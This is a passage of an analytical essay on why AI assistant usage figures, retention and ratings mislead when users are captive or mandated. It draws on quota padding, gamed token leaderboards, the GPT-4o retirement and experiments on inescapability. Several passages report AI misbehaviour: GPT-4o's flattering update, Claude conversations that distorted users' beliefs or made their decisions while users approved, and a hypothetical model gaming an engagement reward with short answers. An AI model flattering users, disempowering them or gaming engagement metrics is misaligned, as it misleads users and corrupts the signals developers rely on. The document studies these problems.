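On average, the students would have paid for the apps to disappear from their campus, even though they used the apps often and wanted a good deal of money to give them up. Such frequent use and a high asking price would normally suggest that the students were better off with the apps.

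These answers are consistent because they involve three situations rather than two. If four weeks with no one on campus using TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, then using it along with everyone else is worth –$24, and quitting alone is worth $55 less, or –$79. The average student therefore uses the app every day rather than quit alone, but would prefer that no one on campus used it. This subtraction is rough because it combines averages from separate questions, but it explains how people can use a product heavily and still wish it didn't exist.

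Retention depends on the $55 difference between using the app and being left out. A company could increase that difference by making the app better or by making life worse for people without it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that Apple's green message bubbles may do the latter. The bubbles show iPhone users that someone in the conversation has a different phone, and some people may buy an iPhone to avoid the stigma.

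The reasons students gave fit this account. Among those who wished an app gone but kept using it, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users mainly cited a fear of missing out. The students weren't simply hostile to technology, since only 5% would have preferred a world without map apps, which people can use alone.

It is less clear how many users are trapped. The amounts of money they chose implied that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. The students were also valuing a joint deactivation that might never happen. The researchers had promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and respondents put the chance of that for Instagram at about 45%. Those who thought it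 more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence.

Posner (2024), in *Labor market traps*, objects that students may not have thought about what they would do with the time they saved. If everyone left TikTok, they might all move to another app and be trapped there too. An experiment on a proposed US ban of TikTok supports part of this objection. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone. Having these alternatives makes a joint departure easier, but the finding doesn't establish that people would be happier on the other apps.

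People occasionally leave together, or threaten to. In Posner's example, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's employees threatened to move to Microsoft as a group unless he returned, although most would probably not have wanted to go alone. Unlike the users of a popular app, they were few, had a great deal of money at stake, and had an offer from Microsoft to hire them all.

### What ties people to an AI assistant

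A chatbot that answers questions in private has little of TikTok's network effect. If everyone else in a student's hall uses a rival assistant, the student gets the same answers as before and doesn't miss any news. Network effects are stronger where people share with each other the work they do with the assistant, as when a team keeps its projects and instructions in one company's system.

Students may also feel they have to use AI because their classmates do. Posner distinguishes traps like TikTok's from competitions for status, in which everyone spends more and nobody gets ahead. Essay-writing could become such a competition if each student would prefer that nobody used AI but fears being the only one without it. This would keep students using some AI assistant without tying them to any particular one. A developer could then lose users to a rival if its product got worse, so its retention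 would still be some evidence of how the product compared with other assistants, but little evidence of whether students were glad to have assistants at all.

Switching costs depend on the history a user has built up with an assistant. An assistant that has stored details of someone's job, family and past projects can give better answers than an equally capable rival without them. This advantage grows with use, so the people with the most experience of a product's faults may also find it hardest to leave. A user can copy a page of personal details into a new assistant in a few minutes, but reconstructing two years of conversations would be harder.

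Prompts, the written instructions that users give a model, are easier to move because they are ordinary text. A teacher with a good prompt for writing quizzes can paste it into another assistant and see within minutes whether it works. A company that has built an assistant into its customer service must reconnect the new model to its records, check who can see what, and test hundreds of cases that may have depended on how the old model behaved. The meta-analysis would class these as procedural costs. They fall on the company as the buyer, so it may be reluctant to change suppliers even if its staff are keen to.

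Subscribers may also keep paying because they forget to cancel. Einav and colleagues' data end before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't be used to estimate how many people pay for an AI assistant they have stopped using. A developer could repeat their analysis with its own billing records, comparing the cancellation rate when subscribers' cards expire with the rate at other times.

An assistant bundled into another product can benefit from that product's lock-in. People may stay on WhatsApp to talk to their relatives and never speak to one of Meta's AI characters, so WhatsApp's retention is not evidence that people like the characters. How often people choose to open a conversation with a character is better evidence, provided the app doesn't start conversations for them or put the character where they will tap it by accident.

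AI assistants are in some ways easier to leave than the products in most markets that economists have studied. A household normally has one health insurance plan, but a person can keep two chatbots open and put the same question to both. They can try a rival before giving anything up, then move over one task at a time. This also makes retention a weaker signal, because someone who sends every difficult question to a new assistant and asks the old one for a recipe once a month still counts as a monthly user of both. The sharp fall in their use of the old assistant would show up in engagement data but not in monthly retention.

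### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users' strongest attachment to an AI product so far may be to GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it planned to shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman said that paying subscribers could keep it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how users reacted when OpenAI tried again, with a retirement date of 13 February 2026.

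According to OpenAI, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. They complained that GPT-5.2, its replacement, was colder and that its new safeguards discouraged the relationships they had formed. Supporters sent thousands of messages during Altman's appearance on a live podcast. Some tried to build their own version through the GPT-4o access that OpenAI still sold to software developers.

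The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, while OpenAI had promised to keep GPT-4o only for those who paid. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it. The share of people using a model is a fair guide to demand only if it is measured among those who had the option.

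Unusually, these users wanted to stay while the company was removing the product. Their attachment would make it hard for them to leave GPT-4o for a better model, but that doesn't show they were locked in. Their efforts to rebuild the model are good evidence of how much they wanted it, and people who go to that trouble would very probably choose it again if they were starting over.

Users' attachment to a model is weak evidence that it was good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated people practise social skills, and that others might grieve for it as they would for a friend. Both could be true of the same person. A developer that sees someone return every evening can't tell whether the conversations are helping them make friends or replacing friends.

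Attachment may be a particularly strong barrier to leaving. In the meta-analysis, relational costs correlated at 0.43 with actual repurchase, compared with 0.14 for procedural costs and 0.11 for financial ones. The relational figure comes from only three studies with 727 customers, none of which involved a product that expresses love to its customers.

The protests also illustrate the two effects of loyalty in Gehlbach's model. Attachment made GPT-4o's users reluctant to accept a substitute and willing to protest. In August OpenAI granted a reprieve, but only to subscribers, who could have responded to a refusal by cancelling. By February OpenAI had fewer GPT-4o users to lose. It did partly address their complaints by taking their liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account in later models and letting users adjust the tone.

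### Which users look captive

Judging by these barriers, most people who use a general chatbot at home are free to leave. They can try a rival in an afternoon without cancelling anything, and they don't need their friends to switch too. Their continued use is reasonable evidence that the assistant is worth having, though the evidence is weaker for someone with years of saved conversations than for someone who started last month. Comparing how often long-term and new users switch assistants would help test this.

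People with a strong attachment to one model or character are harder to classify. They aren't bound by a contract, and some would choose the same companion again. Others may have come to dislike how the relationship affects them but still find it too painful to end. Usage figures would look the same for both groups, so a developer would have to ask users whether they want to stay.

People who find an assistant inside a messaging app or office program often can't easily leave the host product, but they can ignore the assistant. A business that has built its operations around one model can be locked in to the model itself, and it may renew more because rebuilding would be expensive than because the answers are good.

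An organization's employees are in an even weaker position than the organization, because they can't decide to switch assistants, and a usage quota can prevent them from ignoring the one they have.

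## Use required by an employer

Gong and colleagues studied the Chinese medical-device company that demanded 200 queries a month. They had the text and time of every query its employees sent to the in-house assistant, along with personnel records and some sales figures. They could therefore see what people typed to meet the quota, which an ordinary adoption dashboard doesn't record.

### Two hundred queries a month

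The company opened the assistant to all staff outside production on 1 March 2025. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to write a pitch in about ten minutes instead of 40–60. But only 14.8% of employees had sent it at least one query by the end of the month, and on 31 March the chief executive's office announced the quota. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026) reports that employees received a formal warning the first time they fell below 180 queries.

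Many people then tried the assistant for the first time, and the share who had ever used it reached 46% by the end of April and 59% by the end of June. But much of this use was to meet the quota. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. People who used it only when their work called for it would have had no reason to stop at 200. Use also rose toward the end of the month, from about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half to 7–8% on each of the last few days.

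About 31% of the queries either repeated one the same person had sent earlier that month or had nothing to do with work. One employee asked whether air-frying fish would destroy the omega-3, and another asked for a groom's wedding speech.

The 31% figure is only a rough measure of padding. A language model sorted the queries by relevance and agreed closely with three human readers on a sample of 1,000. But a repeat counted only if it matched the earlier query exactly, and a single term from someone's field of work counted as clearly work-related, so an employee could have typed the company's product names one after another without this being counted as padding. The figure may also include genuine use. Some repeats were probably honest attempts to get a better answer, and the person who asked for a wedding speech may well have needed one. The researchers also couldn't see whether anybody used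 the answers.

Three months after the quota began, two in five employees had still never sent a query, despite the threat of a fine.

### Halving the target

Branches told headquarters that employees found the quota of 200 queries time-consuming and hard to reach, and in July headquarters lowered it to 100. It had not looked at how people were using the assistant or what they were typing, although its own logs held all the evidence. In Hirschman's terms, employees corrected the policy through voice. But their complaints were about the quota, so headquarters could act on them without learning whether the assistant's answers were any good.

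Headquarters announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches took it as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept the old target all year. Gong and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of lowering the target. Suppose queries per person fall from 100 to 65 in a branch that switches, and from 100 to 95 in one that doesn't. The estimated effect of switching is then a fall of 30. They applied the same idea to all the branches at once:

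$$Y_{ijt}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta L_{jt}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the outcome for employee $i$ in branch $j$ in month $t$, $L_{jt}$ is 1 if the branch has the lower target and 0 if not, and $\beta$ is the effect of the lower target. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between employees, $\lambda_t$ accounts for changes that affect the whole company in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is whatever remains.

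Employees in branches that switched sent 28.7 fewer queries a month, a 30% drop. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and the change in other queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

The averages conceal two quite different responses. Gong and colleagues separated employees who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target from everyone else:

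| Change in monthly queries per person | All employees | Had been close to 200 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −59.3 | +1.4 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| New and work-related | −2.7 | −20.0 | +14.3 |

Employees who had been close to 200 also sent about 20 fewer work-related queries a month. Those queries may have been padding that looked more like real work, or the higher target may have pushed people into some uses that helped them. Everyone else sent more work-related queries after the target was lowered. This group includes people who had never tried the assistant, and first-time use rose briefly when branches switched, so newcomers may account for part of the increase.

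The company may have lost some useful queries. The 95% confidence interval for the change in work-related queries runs from a fall of about 14 a month to a rise of about 7. When the researchers allowed for a separate trend in each branch, the estimated fall grew from 2.7 to 8.7 a month, though repeated or off-task queries still made up 73% of the total drop.

The sales result is less certain. It rests on salespeople in only eight branches, and the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 15%. An increase as large as 7% is also hard to explain. In the same data, 100 extra junk queries in a month were associated with about 2.5% lower sales. At that rate, the 28 junk queries that each salesperson stopped sending would account for a rise of only 0.7%. Salespeople may have gained more than that from not having to rush through a quota at the end of the month, or the 7% estimate may be too high.

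A hundred extra work-related queries were associated with about 1.8% higher sales. The other kind of query was associated with lower sales, so the total number of queries had no clear relationship with sales. The company enforced this total, which was a poor guide to whether the assistant was helping anyone sell.

The study can't show exactly how much the original mandate achieved, because every branch received it on the same day. More people would probably have tried the assistant eventually without being told to. But a jump from 15% to 46% in one month is hard to attribute to anything but the mandate, and it benefited those who found the assistant useful.

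### What a model could have learned from the logs

The company trained its assistant on internal documents and customer records, and the study doesn't describe any training on employees' queries. If the company had used its logs as Meta and Cursor use theirs, the assistant could have learned some strange behavior.

Meta's character team predicted whether a user would continue chatting within ten minutes. At the medical-device company, an employee who was 40 queries short of the quota on the 30th would continue after almost any answer, and would stop after the 200th query however good the answer was. A model trained to predict this would mostly learn to use the date and the employee's running total. If the company then rewarded the assistant for keeping employees chatting, the assistant might give very short answers, because someone filling a quota can get through those faster.

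Repeated questions would be misleading too. Normally, someone who asks the same thing twice was probably unhappy with the first answer, but an employee who is required to use the system may have pasted the question again without reading the answer. A developer would penalise good answers by treating repeats as complaints, or reward bad ones by treating repeats as engagement.

The signal a quota affects depends on what the quota counts. An internet company in Shenzhen requires AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code and lowers their quarterly ratings if they fall short, according to Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese article on AI use in performance reviews. Cursor's training rewards edits that programmers keep. A quota on AI-written code can distort that signal by giving programmers a reason to keep a bad edit and ask the AI to repair it, whereas a quota on queries shouldn't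 distort it much.

The signal also depends on users wanting the AI to improve. Huxiu quotes an employee who leaves the AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear of being dismissed once it has learned the job. A developer who counted uncorrected answers as good ones would train the model to repeat those mistakes. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports the opposite distortion in a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents, where some workers admitted tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective.

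A developer can easily delete exact repeats from a training set, but would find it much harder to detect an employee who asks a sensible question and closes the window before the answer appears.

### Leaderboards and token counts

Employees who have to type every query can pad their AI use only so much, but AI agents remove that limit. Amazon had an internal dashboard, Kirorank, that scored employees on their activity on Kiro, its AI platform for developers. Some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, which increased Amazon's computing costs. Amazon withdrew the dashboard, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

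Amazon had assured employees that their token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching anyway, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. People can feel obliged to use a tool even when no formal rule requires it. A developer who asked employers for their written policies would have concluded that these employees could use Kiro as little as they liked.

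At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked about 85,000 workers by the tokens they consumed. The total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per person. Nobody could read or write that much in that time, so automated tools must have accounted for most of it. Some heavy users may have got a lot done. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. But a colleague whose agents used as many tokens without producing anything useful would have the same rank.

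Amazon now counts "normalized deployments", a measure meant to capture useful AI-generated code. This is closer to what the company wants from its programmers, but it still doesn't show whether they would choose Kiro over another tool.

By June 2026 several large employers had gone from encouraging AI use to limiting it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart among the companies imposing caps, and attributes the change to cost. The heaviest spenders were paying $7,500 per employee per month. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, July 2026) also linked the change in incentives to rising costs. Salesforce now gives employees monthly AI budgets of $100 to $1,000 depending on their role, and asks for a business case from anyone who needs more (Kervin, 2026, *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role*).

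These companies changed course because of their bills, not because they had found that staff disliked the tools. The change may still improve the usage data. An employee with a limited budget will probably spend it on the tasks where AI helps most, so their choices are better evidence of its value. But a budget can also make the data misleading if the developer can't tell whether someone who stopped using an assistant on the 20th of the month lost interest or ran out of money.

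Some employers still require workers to use AI. In November 2026, the Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot described workplaces with token requirements. Huxiu reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on large AI models, said any team member who had fewer than 100 conversations a day with AI could resign.

### The case for requiring use

People who have barely tried a tool may be wrong about it, and a period of compulsory use can correct them. The best evidence comes from an online education company in China, whose sales staff offered prospective students a trial class. An algorithm could choose the teacher, but staff used it for only about 20% of prospects, mostly those who seemed unlikely to buy, so they were judging it on their least promising cases.

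A company divided 171 sales employees into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use an algorithm, another couldn't, and the third could choose. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, the researchers wanted a fair test of the algorithm and hadn't expected the experiment to change anyone's habits. About as many prospects bought when the algorithm made the choices as when people did, and it took much less work. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, reports that compulsory use raised voluntary use by 15.8 percentage points over the month after the experiment.

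In the compulsory group, the people whose sales results improved most during the three weeks used the algorithm more afterwards, and gave it more of their promising prospects. They seem to have learned that it worked. If people had merely formed a habit, everyone in the group should have continued using it at a similar rate.

The usage data from this experiment were more trustworthy than those from the 200-query mandate for two reasons. First, staff in the compulsory group couldn't pad their figures, because their screens no longer listed teachers and offered only a button that let the algorithm book one, so every use involved a real student. Second, the compulsion ended, and staff who now knew the tool could choose whether to keep using it. Their choices in the following month were better evidence of quality than their compulsory use, and probably better than their occasional use beforehand.

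Cao and colleagues collected their data in 2019 at one company, on a simple matching tool rather than a chatbot. A mandate would presumably have the opposite effect with a bad tool, since staff would see their results get worse and drop it as soon as they could. But the developer would find that out only if the employer lifted the mandate.

Some of the researchers also argue in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* that continued use helps AI improve. That is plausible at the education company, where each booking had a clear outcome, a sale or no sale. It is much less plausible when people can meet a usage quota by asking questions unrelated to their work, such as ones about fish.

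Over time, mandates may also make people like their work less. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT company. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* reports that people who had to use AI described their work as stripped of meaning, and that some lost the motivation to learn new skills. Karunakaran told the Washington Post that "you can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value". In the Post's summary of the research, mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later feel devalued and find ways to "mindlessly check the box".

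The same researchers spent nearly two years watching two similar divisions of the law firm, with the same licence for the same AI drafting tool. One manager presented it as a way to produce documents faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time for, then gave them training and weekly time to experiment. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more. With only two divisions, the study can't separate the effect of the manager's pitch from that of the training and free time. But since both divisions had the same tool, the extra use came from good management, and a developer would be wrong to take it as a sign of a better product.

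### Compulsory software before AI

Researchers who study workplace software noticed this problem long before chatbots. Their standard models predict that people will intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use, but most of the evidence came from settings where people could refuse. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) tested such models in a bank where employees had no choice, and found that these factors were related differently than in voluntary settings. A later review, *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, points out that when an organisation requires people to use a system, their use may not reflect how they feel about it.

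Engelbert and Graeml (2014) argue in *IT acceptance* that it is wrong to speak of an employee "adopting" compulsory software, since the organisation has already made the choice. They also cite DeLone and McLean's view that no use is totally compulsory, because people keep some freedom in how they use a system. Both points apply to the medical-device company, whose employees risked a penalty if they didn't send 200 queries but could decide what to put in them.

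Electronic health records are a more familiar example. A hospital chooses the system, and its doctors then have to use it to write notes, order tests and prescribe drugs. Nearly all of them will log in every working day, however good or bad the system is. In surveys, many clinicians have rated their systems poorly for usability, and those who gave the lowest ratings were more likely to report burnout. The software may not be the cause, since an exhausted doctor may judge everything more harshly, and a badly run hospital may have both clumsy software and tired staff. But the ratings do reveal differences between clinicians that don't show up in log-in records.

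### What a renewed contract measures

A hospital can replace its record system even though its doctors can't, so a renewed contract is some evidence of the buyer's opinion. But the signal is coarse, because one renewal may cover 5,000 employees and a year in which the developer changed the model several times. It can't show which version helped or which employees would have preferred something else.

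The buyer may also base its opinion on usage figures that its own rules produced. Suppose a company requires every employee to use an assistant weekly, and its dashboard then shows that 95% do. An executive who thinks this proves employees like the assistant will renew the contract and probably keep the rule. The developer may then count the high usage and the renewal as two pieces of evidence, even though the same rule produced both.

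Buyers and users often disagree about how well AI is working. Huxiu cites a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees around the world, in which 75% of company leaders thought their AI adoption had succeeded over the past year, compared with 45% of employees. Asking staff more often might not close the gap, because some exaggerate to their bosses how much AI has helped, according to *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026). Employees may speak more freely through a union or works council, which a later section discusses.

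Huxiu suggests that technology companies push staff to use their AI tools partly because they need wide in-house use before they can sell the tools to others. A customer who hears that nearly all of a developer's employees use its assistant should ask whether those employees had a choice.

Renewal is a stronger signal when the buyer has looked at results. The medical-device company's sales figures, for example, were more useful than its query counts. A buyer could also borrow from the education company's experiment by lifting the quota for a month or two before the contract ends. If most staff keep using the assistant for real work, they probably find it worth having. The employer would need to convince staff that nobody was keeping track of their use, and Amazon evidently found this difficult.

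## Satisfaction ratings from people who cannot leave

If usage figures are a poor guide to what employees think of a compulsory assistant, their employer can ask them to rate it. Some won't answer, and being unable to stop using the assistant may also change the answers of those who do. In experiments, being unable to change something has sometimes made people like it more and sometimes less.

### Photographs and posters

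Gilbert and Ebert (2002, *Decisions and Revisions*) ran a photography course for Harvard students. Each student took 12 photographs, learned to print two of them in a darkroom, and then had to give one print away. Some students had a few days to change their minds and swap the prints. For the others, the choice was final because the experimenter was sending the rejected print to England straight away.

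About three days later, the students who couldn't swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than the students who could swap. The effect was fairly large (a correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but the analysis included only 25 students. Another 30 students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

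These students knew the rules before they chose, so those with only one chance may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which people ranked nine art posters, chose between their third and fourth favourites, and only then learned whether they could exchange the poster they chose. Fifteen minutes later, people who couldn't exchange their poster had moved it up their ranking by an average of 0.71 places, while those who could had hardly moved it. This comparison involved 29 people, and the correlation was 0.37.

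Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people first try to change what they don't like, and look for its good points only when they can't. In *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy* (Leiden Psychology Blog), a psychologist who ran several later studies also reports that reversible choices left people less satisfied, because the option to reverse draws attention to whatever is wrong with the choice.

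When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange. Users who cannot leave may therefore report high satisfaction and still want the option to leave.

### Countries that are hard to leave

The students had at least picked their own print, but employees seldom pick the assistant they use at work. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) offers a closer comparison, with experiments on how people judge a system they were mostly born into. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System*, 28 Canadian women read that moving abroad would soon become either harder or easier, then read about inequality between men and women in Canada, including a 20% gap in starting salaries. The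 women who expected emigration to become harder were less likely to blame the country's system for the inequality. Another experiment found a similar effect with students and their own university.

Laurin's (2008) master's thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Thirty-five Canadians read a similar text about emigration and then rated their support for programmes such as soup kitchens and tutoring for poor children. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 5.35 among those who read that leaving would become harder and 6.00 among the rest. Laurin used low support as a rather indirect measure of people defending the status quo. In pilot tests, the text had no detectable effect on people's mood or their attachment to Canada. If being unable to leave affects users in the same way, they might rate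 a product higher without feeling any happier.

The evidence since then is weaker. In *The Effects of Travel Restrictions on Citizens’ Perceptions of State Legitimacy*, Milosav gave some of 308 Serbian students a text about new European Union travel rules. Most measures of how legitimate they considered their state went up, but the increase was statistically significant for only two, and only with one of the text's two versions. With so many comparisons, two positive results could easily be due to chance.

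Related ideas about why people defend the system they live under have failed larger tests. Laurin speculated that the poor might defend their society most, since they are often least able to leave. But FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in a database of replications, cites a large international study in which disadvantaged people were usually either less likely to defend the system or no more likely to. Another entry, *When Your World Must Be Defended*, reports that a study with 497 participants failed to replicate a finding about people choosing products to defend their country. A third, *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, reports that two preregistered experiments in Japan failed to find the effects that an earlier study had obtained by making people feel their society was under threat.

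None of these repeated the emigration experiments, but they are a reason to be cautious about small studies in the same tradition. Developers should take seriously the possibility that users who cannot leave give overly high ratings, but they have no reliable figure to subtract from those ratings.

### When a restriction might not last

Restrictions can also make people angry. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that the reaction depends on whether the restriction is certain. They gave 76 students an article about the safety benefits of lower speed limits in cities. Some students also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that the change still depended on a vote by officials, which would probably pass.

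Compared with students who read only about safety, those told the limit was certain to take effect liked the idea more, and those told it might not take effect liked it less. Among frequent drivers, the two effects were almost equal and opposite, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40. Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

A second experiment, with 258 Americans, looked at reactions to a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that a ban was certain in the United States thought that being able to use a phone while driving mattered less to them than people who read the same about India. People who read that the American ban was uncertain thought that being able to do so mattered more, even if they had read that officials had only quite a small chance of rejecting the ban.

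If users react the same way, ratings of a compulsory assistant could fall when management announces that it is reviewing the requirement, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Survey wording might matter too. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to an organisation's restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were mentally occupied with something else. A question that begins "As you are required to use this assistant" may therefore get a harsher answer than one that just asks how good the assistant is.

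All these participants were reacting to a paragraph about a rule, usually one that hadn't taken effect. Someone who has lived with a rule for two years may feel differently.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers have long debated how much weight to give the contentment of people with few options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if a person comes to want something less because they can't have it, through a process they don't notice or control. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to be content and from discovering through experience what one likes. An employee who has discovered that an assistant suits them should still like it when others become available. If they had only adapted to having no choice, they should come to like it less.

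The economist Amartya Sen used a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, to show how misleading people's own reports can be. Nearly half the widowers surveyed said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were notoriously deprived. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health or get an education, and not only at how satisfied they are.

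Critics object that this is paternalistic, because an outsider decides that someone's contentment doesn't count. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tried to answer the objection without giving up the idea. She pointed out that a choice that looks like submission may be a sensible bargain in bad circumstances. She thinks a preference deserves suspicion if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, developed in conditions that were bad for them, and would probably change in better ones. Even then, suspicion is a reason to talk to the person, not to overrule them.

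A developer doesn't need to decide whether its users are really content, which avoids much of this difficulty. Gilbert and Ebert's students may truly have liked their prints more when they couldn't swap them, but the prints were no better. Similarly, a developer can believe an employee who gives an assistant four stars and still doubt that the assistant is as good as one that gets four stars from people with a choice.

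Captive users' ratings may not fully show that an assistant has got worse. Suppose users who can leave would lower their rating from 8 to 4. If being stuck adds one point to every rating, captive users' ratings fall from 9 to 5, and the decline is just as visible. But captive users may make more excuses for a bad assistant than for a good one. If their ratings fall only from 8 to 6, the developer sees half of the decline.

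### Resentment, and ratings a manager can see

Some captive users probably rate too harshly. An employee who is angry about their employer's quota may give one star to an assistant they would have liked if they had found it themselves. The developer could then spend months improving answers that were already good, even though the complaint was about the quota.

Other employees may write whatever they think their manager wants to read, which is probably praise if the manager chose the assistant. As the previous section described, some staff exaggerate to their bosses how much AI has helped. But employees who expect to lose their jobs if they review the assistant well have a reason to criticise it. A promise of confidentiality helps only if employees believe it, and in a team of four a manager may still recognise who wrote a comment.

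These biases can cancel out, so an average that looks reasonable may combine ratings that are too high with others that are too low. An employer could separate them by changing one condition at a time and asking the same people again:

| What mainly explains the rating | If people become free to leave | If answers become anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Their opinion of the product | Little change | Little change |
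| Adaptation to being stuck | It falls | Little change |
| Resentment of the rule | It rises | Little change |
| A wish to please a manager | Little change while the manager can see it | It falls |

Surveys need to include the people who leave. Suppose 60 of 100 employees rate an assistant 8 out of 10 and the other 40 rate it 3, for an average of 6. When the employer stops requiring them to use it, 30 of the unhappy employees quit using it. The average among the remaining users rises to about 7.3, although nobody has changed their mind. An employer who surveyed only current users would see the rise that the table predicts for resentment.

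Laurin and colleagues' results suggest taking the first ratings before anyone hears that the rule might change, and the second after the new rule is settled. A single survey the next day may be too early, because people's feelings about a product may take a while to adjust after their freedom to leave it changes. In the photography experiment, the groups still differed about a week after the chance to swap had expired, though by then the evidence for the difference was marginal (p = 0.06).

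### Approval of harmful conversations

Users who are free to leave can also approve of an AI system that is harming them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used automatic classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

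The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it was not simply due to people giving kinder ratings when they talk about relationships.

The ratings differed more where there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. In one group of about 50 cases, people had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held these beliefs, and some thanked Claude. But approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values or accepted judgements that weren't really theirs.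 A common theme was "I should have listened to my own intuition", and some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once.

This seems to be a difference in what users can notice. Someone who has sent a disastrous message soon finds out, but someone with a false belief doesn't know it is false. The rating depends on whether the user has recognised the harm by the time they give it.

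Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They would have missed a user who clicked thumbs-up and regretted it days later, so the study is only a partial comparison of immediate approval with later regret. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a less disempowering answer.

The researchers also checked whether a reward model would encourage such answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best answer. Picking from a larger number of answers had little effect on how often the chosen one was disempowering. This reward model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so one trained mainly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do worse.

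Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer a mode trained for users' long-term well-being, judged by outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals. To avoid paternalism, they propose letting users choose the mode themselves and overrule the assistant when it disagrees with them. An employee whose company chose the mode would lose the first protection.

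### Harms that people like and harms they get used to

None of this research tested whether people rate an AI system differently because they can't leave it. The reasons to expect an effect come from studies of photographs, posters and government policies. Claude's consumers could have switched to another chatbot, so something other than being unable to leave must explain why they approved of disempowering conversations. A developer would need different methods to detect that problem than to detect users adapting to a system they can't leave.

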